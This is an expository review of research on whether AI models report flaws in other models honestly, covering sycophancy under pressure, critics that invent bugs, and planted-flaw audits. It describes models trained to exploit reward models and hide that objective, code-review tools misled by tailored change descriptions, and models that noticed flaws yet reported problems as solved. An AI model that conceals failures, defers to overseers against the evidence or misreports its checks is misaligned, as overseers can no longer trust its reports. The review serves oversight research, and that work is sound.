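An average over clear-cut targets would make A look more independent than it is in the cases that matter most. The safety team is most likely to want a second opinion on a target that is hard to judge, and A may find it hard too. The team can report the effect of its own opinion separately for targets on which A gave the same answer in every run without a cue and targets on which A's answers varied.

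### Corrections and capitulations

If A first clears B but reports concealment after an objection, it may have reread the conversations and found something it had missed, or it may have given the team the answer they seemed to want. A flip rate, the share of answers that change after an objection, counts both cases the same way.

To tell them apart, Huang and Zhang used arithmetic questions with known answers. In each question, they described a short program that repeatedly updates two counters and asked whether one counter would end above or below a given number. They tested six models and compared how often pressure overturned wrong answers and right ones, allowing for whether the answer was the one the model usually gave.

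When the user gave a fairly confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, and when the user said its answer wasn't right, the gap was 65 points. The objections apparently prompted the model to check its work. In the control, 15% of its replies showed calculation, compared with 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections and opinions. About nine in ten of those replies with calculation ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse. Given the same fairly confident opinion, it abandoned right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, and 98% of its replies that showed no work switched to the user's side. In one of those replies, the model announced a careful recalculation through all 54 rounds but showed none of it and gave a new wrong number.

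Showing the work doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When the models recalculated from scratch, over 98% of the replies contained only correct written steps. The errors were in the final value, which some replies asserted without writing out the remaining steps. A flaw report can fail the same way if it lists accurate observations about B and then draws a conclusion they don't support.

These results come from moral judgements and arithmetic, not audits of AI models, and each kind of pressure was a single sentence, so the exact figures may not carry over to flaw reports. Recording the direction of each change would still be useful, because the team would want to keep objecting to a reporter like Sonnet 4.6 and stop objecting to one like Haiku 4.5.

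### Cues that name the flaw

Changing only the overseer's opinion is difficult because the timing of the opinion may also affect the model's response. SycEval, a 2025 sycophancy benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, compared objections made before the model answered with objections made afterwards. On mathematics questions, it found more sycophancy when the objection came first (61.75% against 56.52%) and attributed the difference to timing. It found no significant difference on medical questions.

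Gupta and colleagues noticed that SycEval's early and late objections differed in content as well as timing. An objection made before the model answers has to propose an answer, as in "Why is the answer X?", while one made afterwards can just say "I think you are wrong." SycEval used four strengths of objection, and at the two weakest, only the early objection named an answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote a late objection that names an answer and tested it on three small open models.

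Naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the strength of the objection. Once both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five combinations of model and task, and models gave in less when the objection came first. Two of the three used Llama-3.1-8B and the third used Qwen2.5-3B. Neither test of Qwen3-4B showed a reversal. SycEval had tested larger commercial models, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know how much of its published difference came from naming an answer.

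The position of a formatting instruction also affected how often models gave in to an objection. Moving an instruction to reply with only a letter from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often, on the same questions. The two instructions weren't worded identically, so the researchers repeated the test on free-form questions, moving one unchanged sentence. This reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in by 5 points and had no effect on Qwen3-4B. Nearly all of the improvement came from Llama giving up fewer right answers, which an overall flip rate would not have shown.

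The same mistake is easy to make with flaw reports. "We have doubts about B" and "We suspect that B conceals failed tests" both express suspicion, but A also learns from the second where to look. If A finds the concealment only after the second request, the hint may have helped it search. The control should therefore name concealment without giving an opinion about it, as all three requests in the six-condition test do. To measure the effect of naming concealment, the team can add a request to report any defect and compare the two.

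### When suspicion is a reason to believe

An overseer's opinion can be evidence. If engineers who have worked with B for months suspect it of concealing failures, A would be unreasonable to ignore their suspicion, and moving towards their view doesn't by itself make A sycophantic.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to separate sycophantic changes in a model's estimates from justified ones. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is before it sees a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. From these answers, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence. They compare that with the probability it actually states when nobody gives an opinion, when a named third person thinks the outcome is true, and when the user does. This requires no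 answer key because the standard is calculated from the model's own estimates.

For example, A might estimate a 20% chance that B conceals failed tests. It then learns that B deleted a log file, which A considers four times as likely if B conceals failures as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so A's estimate should now be 50%. Suppose A's estimate is actually 35% when nobody gives an opinion, and 48% when the team says it believes B is guilty. The second estimate is closer to the 50% implied by A's own figures, but only because the team's opinion happened to push it in the right direction. A still gives the deleted file too little weight, and the opposite opinion might have pushed its estimate further from 50%.

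Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy can mask under-updating in this way. When GPT-4o-mini had moved its estimate too little and the user's opinion pushed it further, its typical error fell by about 10 percentage points. When it had already moved too far, the push raised the error by about 10 points. Across all cases the error hardly changed, so an overseer who looked only at the overall error could conclude that the user's opinion did no harm. Part of this is arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error.

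The comparison with a third person helps show whether the source of the opinion matters. About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total movement already appeared when the belief belonged to someone else. In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, almost all of the movement appeared only when the belief was the user's, which is harder to explain as a reasonable response to evidence. But the third-person version isn't perfectly neutral, because mentioning one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it. The Bayesian standard is also rough, since the models' estimates missed their own Bayesian answers by about 30 points on average even when the request contained no opinion. The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, and none involved looking for defects.

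The safety team can make the same comparison by telling A in some runs that another group suspects B. But even if A updates reasonably on the team's opinion, the team would count its own suspicion twice when it relies on A's report. The team would do better to give A any concrete evidence it has, leave out its opinion, and ask what A found in the conversations.

The team could also choose the opinion by tossing a coin and tell A that it had done so. The opinion would then carry no information about B, so A would have no good reason to shift its report towards it. But A would also know it was being tested and might behave differently from usual.

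### Requests that presuppose a flaw

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure sycophancy in ordinary prose instead of asking for probabilities. They compiled 349 factual claims and had two AI models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, generate 11,172 requests expressing different degrees of belief in them. The same two models then judged how strongly each request and each reply supported the claim. The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the reply's apparent belief against the user's, measured on a logarithmic scale. A score of 20 means the reply's apparent belief moves a fifth as far as the user's on that scale. If a user's apparent belief rises from 50% to 90%, a reply that would otherwise express 50% belief moves to about 65% with a score of 28 and about 82% with a score of 70.

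To keep new evidence out of the requests, the researchers chose claims about which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, had the requests written without new evidence, and dropped any request in which either judge found some. An audit can't easily meet the first condition, because people who have trained or used B often know things about it that A doesn't. For flaw reports, the team therefore has to control the evidence in the request itself.

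The score also has to allow for cases where a model is simply following instructions. A student who asks for arguments in favour of school uniforms to prepare for a debate doesn't need the model's opinion. But if a doctor says a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report justifying discharge, the doctor needs to know if the symptoms suggest otherwise. Botas and colleagues count an instruction only if two other AI models are each at least 90% certain that it matters whether the claim is true.

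Even with that restriction, all 18 models followed the user more in instructions than in conversation. Among the leading models, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation and 19 in instructions, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 28 and 70. The size of these differences is less certain than their direction, because using one judge alone instead of the other changed the instruction scores by 6 to 34 points. The ranking of models stayed much the same.

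This matters for flaw reports because a request for one is usually an instruction. "Write up the defect in B" presupposes that there is a defect, and a reporter that would dispute the claim in conversation may accept it when asked to write a document. "Determine whether B has this defect, and say so if you find no evidence of it" lets the reporter complete the task without finding a defect. The team can test both wordings. If the reporter describes a defect in a clean copy under the first wording, it may only be following a badly worded instruction, but the report is still false.

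### Sycophancy without a flattered person

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object to how researchers use the word "sycophancy". It means flattering someone to gain favour, but none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' behaviour as sycophantic. The studies also measure different things under the same name, and asking a model "Are you sure?" doesn't distinguish sycophancy from ordinary instability in its answers. When researchers haven't studied how people perceive a model's behaviour, Batzner and colleagues recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

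The objection is fair against anyone who infers a motive from a flip rate. It matters less for testing flaw reports, because the team needs to know whether A would have said the same thing without the cue, not whether A wants approval or anyone feels flattered. Subtracting the control also answers part of the complaint about instability, since an unstable reporter changes its answer in the control too. The remaining effect might come from deference, from treating the opinion as evidence, or from a learned habit of repeating words in the request, and the team can't tell which from its size.

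The opinions researchers script as cues may not resemble what a worried engineer writes to A late in a project, and the difference between stated opinions and bare challenges shows that such details can change the result. A team could collect its staff's real requests and remove or reverse the opinions in them. It could also ask staff which of A's reports they find convincing, since a false report does harm only if someone acts on it.

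The Greek meaning of "sycophant" suits this subject better than the modern one. According to Batzner and colleagues, the word came to describe Athenians who made false accusations for personal advantage.

### Reports that stay the same

If A reports concealment equally often under all three requests, the team's stated opinion didn't produce the report. The report may still be wrong, because a reporter that calls every target flawed or makes the same honest mistake each time would pass this test. The human simulator from *Eliciting latent knowledge* could also pass, since it needs no hint.

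Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs can get a good Pander Score. Some recent models almost never change their answers on at least some tasks. In the moral stories, GPT-6 Astra changed its first recorded answers only twice in 24,000 replays. Those stories had no answer key, so the result doesn't show whether the answers were good.

Detailed reasoning can make a wrong answer more resistant to pressure. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with their own texts. When the text contained a complete and correct derivation, pressure overturned the answer only 4 to 6 points more often than the control did, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave just the result. They then introduced an error into one step and carried it through to a wrong result. Compared with stating the wrong result alone, this reduced the effect of pressure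 by 29 and 41 points under the two challenges they tried. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of replies to one challenge and 38% of replies to the other. The protection varied with the model and the wording, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it reversed on new problems when the user stated an opinion. Even so, a long flaw report with a mistake in the middle may withstand objections better than a bare accusation.

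Holding the target fixed also means that any fault in the material affects every run. If the selected conversations make an honest B look deceptive, A may report concealment under every cue, and repeating the test on the same conversations won't reveal the problem.

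## Critics that find flaws because they were asked to

The request "Find the bug in this program" presupposes a flaw even when the overseer gives no opinion. "List the three most serious problems" is worse, because a reporter that has found only one real problem must either invent two more or return a shorter list than requested.

Rewards can push a critic in the same direction. Suppose a critic gains R for a true report, loses C for a false one, and gets nothing for silence. If it puts probability p on the flaw being real, reporting pays when

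p × R > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (R + C)

If the reward for a true report equals the penalty for a false one, the critic should report only flaws it thinks are more likely than not to be real. If the penalty is a ninth of the reward, it should report any flaw it thinks is more than 10% likely to be real, and if there is no penalty, it should report every suspicion. A smaller penalty therefore lowers the critic's criterion for reporting. The wording of a request can also lead to more reports by raising p, the probability the critic assigns to a flaw being real, since people who write "find the bug" usually have one.

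A critic that makes ten complaints, each with an independent 10% chance of being right, has a 65% chance of getting at least one right, although on average nine are wrong. An overseer who checks only whether the critique caught the bug will rate that list highly.

### Training on inserted bugs

OpenAI faced this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to review ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explained each one as though they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, recording whether each one caught the inserted bug, overlooked anything serious, or contained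 a trivial complaint or a fake problem. OpenAI used the contractors' overall ratings to train the critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The contractors agreed with each other much more when they had a known, inserted bug to check against, and critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated evaluations. But most of the training examples came from code with inserted bugs, so CriticGPT seldom saw a program for which the right response was to find nothing. False reports still carried some penalty, because the contractors were instructed to prefer accurate critiques and avoid trivial complaints.

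CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than the human contractors, who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Among the models tested, the ones that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and critiques with more claims were more likely to include any particular bug.

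The researchers built a control for this trade-off. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total:

total = preference model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

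For a given level of comprehensiveness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the model did alone at any setting of the bonus. The contractors could edit CriticGPT's draft, and they often deleted comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer fake and trivial problems than CriticGPT's. A person who can recognise a false claim has knowledge that the critic lacks or didn't use, so the pair tells real bugs from imaginary ones better than the critic alone. Even so, raters preferred the pairs' critiques to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's (63%).

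McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers, mostly not code, that a first contractor had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who had read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic evidently found some real problems, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem, and the critique may have swayed the contractors. In the other 76% of cases, the problem was too small to matter much or didn't exist.

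Both of the study's main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the results show how often CriticGPT caught a bug but not how often it would find fault with bug-free code.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired each task with a correct program and a buggy one. Every prompt asked whether the program met its written requirement, and the models couldn't run any code. The shortest prompt asked for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest told the model to explain any "no" answer and then supply a corrected program.

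The table gives the results on HumanEval. A false alarm is rejecting correct code, and a miss is accepting buggy code.

| Model | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation | False alarms, with explanation and fix | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
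| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

All five models raised more false alarms with the longest request than with the shortest on all three benchmarks. Asking for an explanation alone more than doubled GPT-4o's false alarms on HumanEval but slightly reduced those of Gemini and Mistral.

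On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones when given the shortest request. With the longest request, it rejected 451 correct programs and accepted almost no buggy ones. The extra caution therefore added about 14 false alarms for each additional bug caught. The likelihood ratio of a rejection fell from 2.7 to 1.1, so a rejection under the longest request was almost no evidence of a bug.

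Most of this looks like a shift in criterion. By the equal-width formulas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's criterion on HumanEval moved from −0.7 to −1.1, while its d′ rose from 2.6 to 2.9. The increase in d′ depends on three missed bugs.

The structure of the longest request is a likelier cause of the fault-finding than any reasoning the models did while writing their explanations. The request has three steps, and the last two apply only if the answer is no. It also asks for the verdict first, so if the models kept to that order, the explanation came too late to affect it. Jin and Chen didn't test the effect of this structure directly, which they could have done by asking for an explanation and some further work after a yes as well.

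The models seldom rejected correct code over style or speed. In 48% of their 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, they claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. They relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task in 14%, alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to") in 13%, and misread the task in 12%. Jin and Chen suggest making the critic cite the exact requirement that the code violates and give an input that shows the failure. A critic that suspects a boundary error would then have to find a failing input or say that it only suspects the error.

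### Running the proposed fix

Testing a model's fix can help check its claim that a program is wrong. If the revised program behaves exactly like the original, the model has corrected nothing. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. Whenever a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, the filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description.

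| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and has the model judge again, up to twice; if doubt remains, keeps the rejection |

The following error rates are averages over the five models, all under the longest request.

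| Benchmark | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

False alarms fell by more than half on every benchmark, and misses rose slightly. Misses rose most on QuixBugs because its tests are often weak, and when a buggy program passes a weak test, the filter overrules a correct rejection.

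The results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the filter had the benchmark's tests, which help define which programs count as correct. A developer with tests that good could run them without using a model to judge the program. Many of the remaining false alarms presumably come from generated tests that check for more than the task required, or from rejections without a usable fix. Jin and Chen don't report how well the filter works with generated tests alone, which is how a developer with only a written requirement would have to use it.

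The filter also needs a target that can be run in two versions. If A reports that B conceals failed tests, A can't supply a corrected B. But A could rewrite the passage it objects to as an honest model would have written it, and the safety team could check whether the rewrite changes anything except tone.

### Patched code and reassuring descriptions

Patched software makes a harder test than short exercises because the two versions of a file may differ by only a few lines. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files that developers had repaired, all from open-source projects. The median file had about 700 lines, and the median repair changed five. Six models examined every file under five versions of the request. One version was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested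 or asserted that it was secure.

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable files flagged | Neutral: patched files flagged | "Secure": vulnerable files flagged | "Secure": patched files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
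| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

Under the neutral request, the models flagged patched files almost as often as vulnerable ones. The highest likelihood ratio, for Claude Opus 4.5, was only about 1.1. Five of the models had detection rates above 95%, so they would have looked accurate in a test that used only vulnerable files. Some of the flags on patched files may have been right, because a long file can contain a second, unrepaired vulnerability. But a flag from any of these models gave the overseer almost no evidence about whether the known vulnerability was still there.

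The "secure" columns show the results when the request included a firm assertion that the file was free of particular kinds of vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini flagged nine of the 247 vulnerable files, down from 240. Detection rates fell by between 16 and 60 percentage points in four other models, while Opus 4.5's fall of 7 points wasn't statistically significant. False alarms fell even further than detections in all six models, so the reassurance looks like an improvement when judged by overall accuracy. It is a bad result for a security team, because shipping a vulnerable file is usually worse than checking a sound one twice.

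Suspicious requests made little difference to most models, which were already flagging nearly everything. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose detection rate fell from 68% to 44% after a mild hint that the file might have vulnerabilities, but rose to 83% when the request named the type of vulnerability. A team could therefore be wrong to assume that a suspicious request will make its reviewer stricter.

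Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit, two review tools in real use, on changes that would bring back 33 known vulnerabilities across 20 projects. Developers normally attach a description to a proposed change, and the tools read it along with the code. Stock reassuring phrases didn't work and sometimes raised suspicion, but descriptions tailored to the change and the reviewer got approval for 32 of the 33. When they withheld the descriptions, the tools detected the vulnerability again in every affected case.

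The tools could therefore find these vulnerabilities in the code, but the descriptions had stopped the tools from finding or reporting them. Some of the descriptions contained false technical arguments, and a reviewer that accepts a false argument may have tried to check it and failed, which isn't quite the same as deferring to an opinion. In either case, the overseer's remedy is to have the reviewer examine the code before it reads the author's description. Withholding the description altogether could leave the reviewer unaware of an intention that the code doesn't make obvious.

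### Problems that have no solution

Asking a model to find errors doesn't necessarily make it invent them. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on engineering mechanics problems. In one test, 13 models each reviewed 21 worked solutions and a copy of each solution in which the researchers had inserted one wrong step. Twelve models detected at least 19 of the 21 errors, and Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 14. The 273 reviews of unaltered solutions produced only two false alarms, both from GPT-5.5.

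Yang and Wang's results differ sharply from Jin and Chen's, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Yang and Wang used newer models, and a worked calculation leaves less room for imagined requirements than a one-sentence description of a program. Skill at the task can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku 4.5 solved only 13 of 52 comparable problems and still raised no false alarms. Each model checked only 21 clean solutions, so a false-alarm rate of up to about 13% in any one of them could have gone undetected.

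The models did much worse when the flaw was in the question and nobody had asked them to look for one. Yang and Wang wrote 20 problems, each in a consistent and a flawed version. The flaws included missing, contradictory or physically impossible data. When simply asked to solve the problems, the 13 models together rejected 55% of the flawed versions and none of the consistent ones. Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the 20 flawed versions, and Haiku 4.5 rejected three.

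In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found even lower rates on questions that combine text and images. They introduced flaws into 3,146 questions, for example by making the text contradict the picture, and didn't tell the 14 models answering them that anything might be wrong. On average, the models objected to 33.2% of the questions. A model that quietly corrected a question and answered it got no credit, so the figure leaves out flaws that models noticed but didn't mention.

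The Qwen3-VL models objected most often, to 53% to 60% of the questions, compared with 32% for GPT-5.1. But when GPT-5.1 did object, its explanations of the flaws averaged 1.79 out of 2, compared with 1.36 for one of the Qwen models. The Qwen models may therefore object more readily and on weaker grounds. The detection score can't confirm this, because Li and colleagues calculate it only on damaged questions, and a model that objected to every question would score 100%.

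Yang and Wang's consistent versions provide that missing comparison. They repeated their test with a warning to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data and not to solve a flawed problem. The reply form now had options for "solved" and "flawed" and a field for the type of defect. The models rejected 92% of the flawed problems, up from 55%, and just under 5% of the consistent ones, up from zero. Eight of the twelve false alarms came from one model, gpt-oss-120b.

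Shahriar and colleagues' request for security violations had raised detections and false alarms by nearly the same amount. This warning differed in two ways. It named the kinds of flaws to look for, which could direct a model to evidence it would otherwise have missed. It also let the models answer "solved", so they could complete the task without finding a flaw. The study doesn't show which difference mattered more, or whether the engineering problems were just easier to judge than the code.

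On harder problems, the warning also led some models to raise more false alarms. Yang and Wang tried it on nine pairs of problems that combine two kinds of mechanical behaviour, such as a beam that both bends elastically and yields. Every model that had missed a flaw on these problems caught more of them, but five of the 14 models raised more false alarms, up to three in nine. In a later test on up to 30 such pairs, the researchers changed only the reply form and gave no instruction to check. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from nine, but solved 19 of the 30 consistent ones, down from 24. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 30 flawed problems, up from 27, and solved four fewer of the consistent ones.

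### Inability or compliance

A miss or a false alarm can come from inability or from compliance with the request, and better wording will do little about inability.

Yang and Wang's design separates these best, because the consistent version of each problem shows whether the model can do the mechanics. Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 30 harder problems in their consistent form but rejected only five of the matching 25 flawed versions. AI raters, who didn't know which model had written which reply, then read the 23 replies in which it had missed a flaw. In eight, Opus 4.8 had stated the flaw and still marked the problem as solved. In six, it had made a check that should have revealed the flaw but drawn the wrong conclusion, and in nine it hadn't checked. About a third of its misses were therefore failures to report something it had noticed, though no human expert has confirmed the raters' classifications.

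The newer models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together missed 12 of 90 flaws, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them the model answered a corrected version of the problem, for instance by ignoring a gauge reading that contradicted the rest of the data. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction and might welcome it, but a program that read only the status field would record the problem as solved. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose.

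This evidence doesn't establish sycophancy, because the original form offered only "solved" and "cannot solve", and neither fits a problem that the model has repaired and then solved. When the form offered "flawed", Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, compared with 12 under the original form in the same period. But Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in earlier runs with the original form, and Yang and Wang can't say whether the model behind the service had changed. An overseer comparing two forms of request should therefore run both during the same period.

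The consistent versions also showed that one model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, only seemed to detect flaws. It rejected ten of the 30 flawed problems but also 14 of the consistent ones, and its stated reason was always that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand.

Another way to catch empty detections is to check whether the reporter named the right flaw. In that test, 275 of the 279 rejections by the other 13 models did. The code reviewers did far worse. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' stated reasons on vulnerable files with the actual repairs. Under the neutral request, between 46% (Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the reasons pointed to something other than the known vulnerability, and the share was above half for every model except Opus 4.5. In Jin and Chen's study, correct rejections of buggy programs identified the right type of bug between 38% and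 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, according to GPT-4o as judge. The explanations almost always described the symptom correctly, but the most common symptom was wrong output, which is a safe guess for any program a model has decided to reject.

Jin and Chen's comparison of requests isolates the effect of wording, since the model and the program stay the same. It can't explain why the models still rejected between 25% and 75% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict. Those errors could reflect weak understanding, a general readiness to find fault, or ambiguous task descriptions.

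In a clearer case of inability, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one of which passed the tests, along with an early critic's comments on both. The comments didn't significantly help them pick the correct solution, because the critic couldn't spot the bugs.

A verdict that contradicts its explanation is a warning sign that an overseer can spot without knowing which of the two is right. GPT-4o's verdicts contradicted its explanations 61 times in Jin and Chen's study, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the program while its explanation read as though the code were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually made the opposite error, accepting the program while describing a defect in it, so an overseer who read only its verdicts would miss those defects.

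## Planted flaws and clean copies in audits of AI models

To measure a reporter's hit rate and false-alarm rate, testers need targets whose flaws they already know. For code, collections of buggy programs and their repaired versions exist. For AI models, testers can plant a flaw themselves or use models in which other researchers have planted one. They also need clean copies for comparison.

### Building a flawed model and its twin

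Suppose the safety team wants to know how far to trust A when it says that a model conceals failed tests. Testers train one copy of a model to conceal failed tests in certain circumstances and keep a clean copy. They check that the trained copy conceals failures and that the clean copy doesn't. Someone outside the team then labels the copies X and Y at random and keeps the key. A examines both under the same neutral request, and nobody opens the key until A has reported. The people who write to A during the audit shouldn't know the key, because their follow-up questions could hint at which copy has the flaw.

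The simplest twin is the original model, but unlike the flawed copy, it has had no extra training. A reporter might notice a side effect of the training, such as stilted replies, and pick out the flawed copy without finding the flaw. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a closer match. They made five pairs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One flawed copy ignored obvious dangers in a user's plans whenever its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. Its twin was trained on the same kind of questions and instructions, but always with the responsible answer. The match was imperfect because the flawed copies were trained on about twice as many examples.

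If the safety team made both copies from B and B already concealed failed tests, the "clean" copy would conceal them too, and the team would count A's correct reports about it as false alarms. The team would do better to start from a model it has studied more thoroughly, or to train the clean copy to disclose failures and then check that it does.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a blind audit in which people examined a model whose flaw its makers already knew. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models (also called preference models) might make. One was giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

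The model also exploited the other five. All the 52 habits have in common is that the model believed reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general. It admitted this freely until they trained it not to.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three received a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth received none. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told every team one of the 52 habits and asked it to explain the cause and list the model's other bad habits with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded. They had found the small set of documents that taught the model about the errors, and could then read the full list there or get it by questioning the model. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes.

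Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, because there were only four teams and a real flaw may not come with documents that explain it. The audit also had no clean copy, and the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, though not what. The three successes therefore can't show how often such teams would accuse a sound model. When the auditors asked the model to rate itself on various traits, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but this is weak evidence without an ordinary model's rating for comparison.

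The researchers compare the usual way of evaluating AI systems to the opening of *King Lear*, where Lear divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him. The daughters know what he is judging, so two flatter him, and the third loses her share by giving a measured answer. An overseer that rewards the reports it hoped for makes the same mistake. A planted flaw gives the overseer a question whose true answer it already knows, which Lear didn't have.

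A later replication of the experiment shows how much an audit can depend on the way testers hide the flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on the open Llama 3.3 70B and tried two methods of drawing admissions from it. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, it continues a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely. These methods had revealed information about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but the rates were close to zero in the rebuilt model after it was trained against admissions. No teams audited the rebuilt model, so the study doesn't show whether people could have found its objective by other means.

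### AuditBench

One flawed model can't show whether an auditing method works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, training each of 14 hidden behaviours into four models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

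Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. The researchers trained half the models on conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing an assistant that has it. They then trained every model not to confess. Half the models learned only from examples of evasive replies, while the other half also learned from confessions marked as bad replies, which made those models harder to audit.

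The reporter was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could hold ordinary conversations with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten predictions. Another AI model, instructed to reject vague matches, counted the audit as a success if any prediction captured the planted behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each of the 56 models.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
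|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words an AI model has written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Replies from a target whose activations researchers had pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

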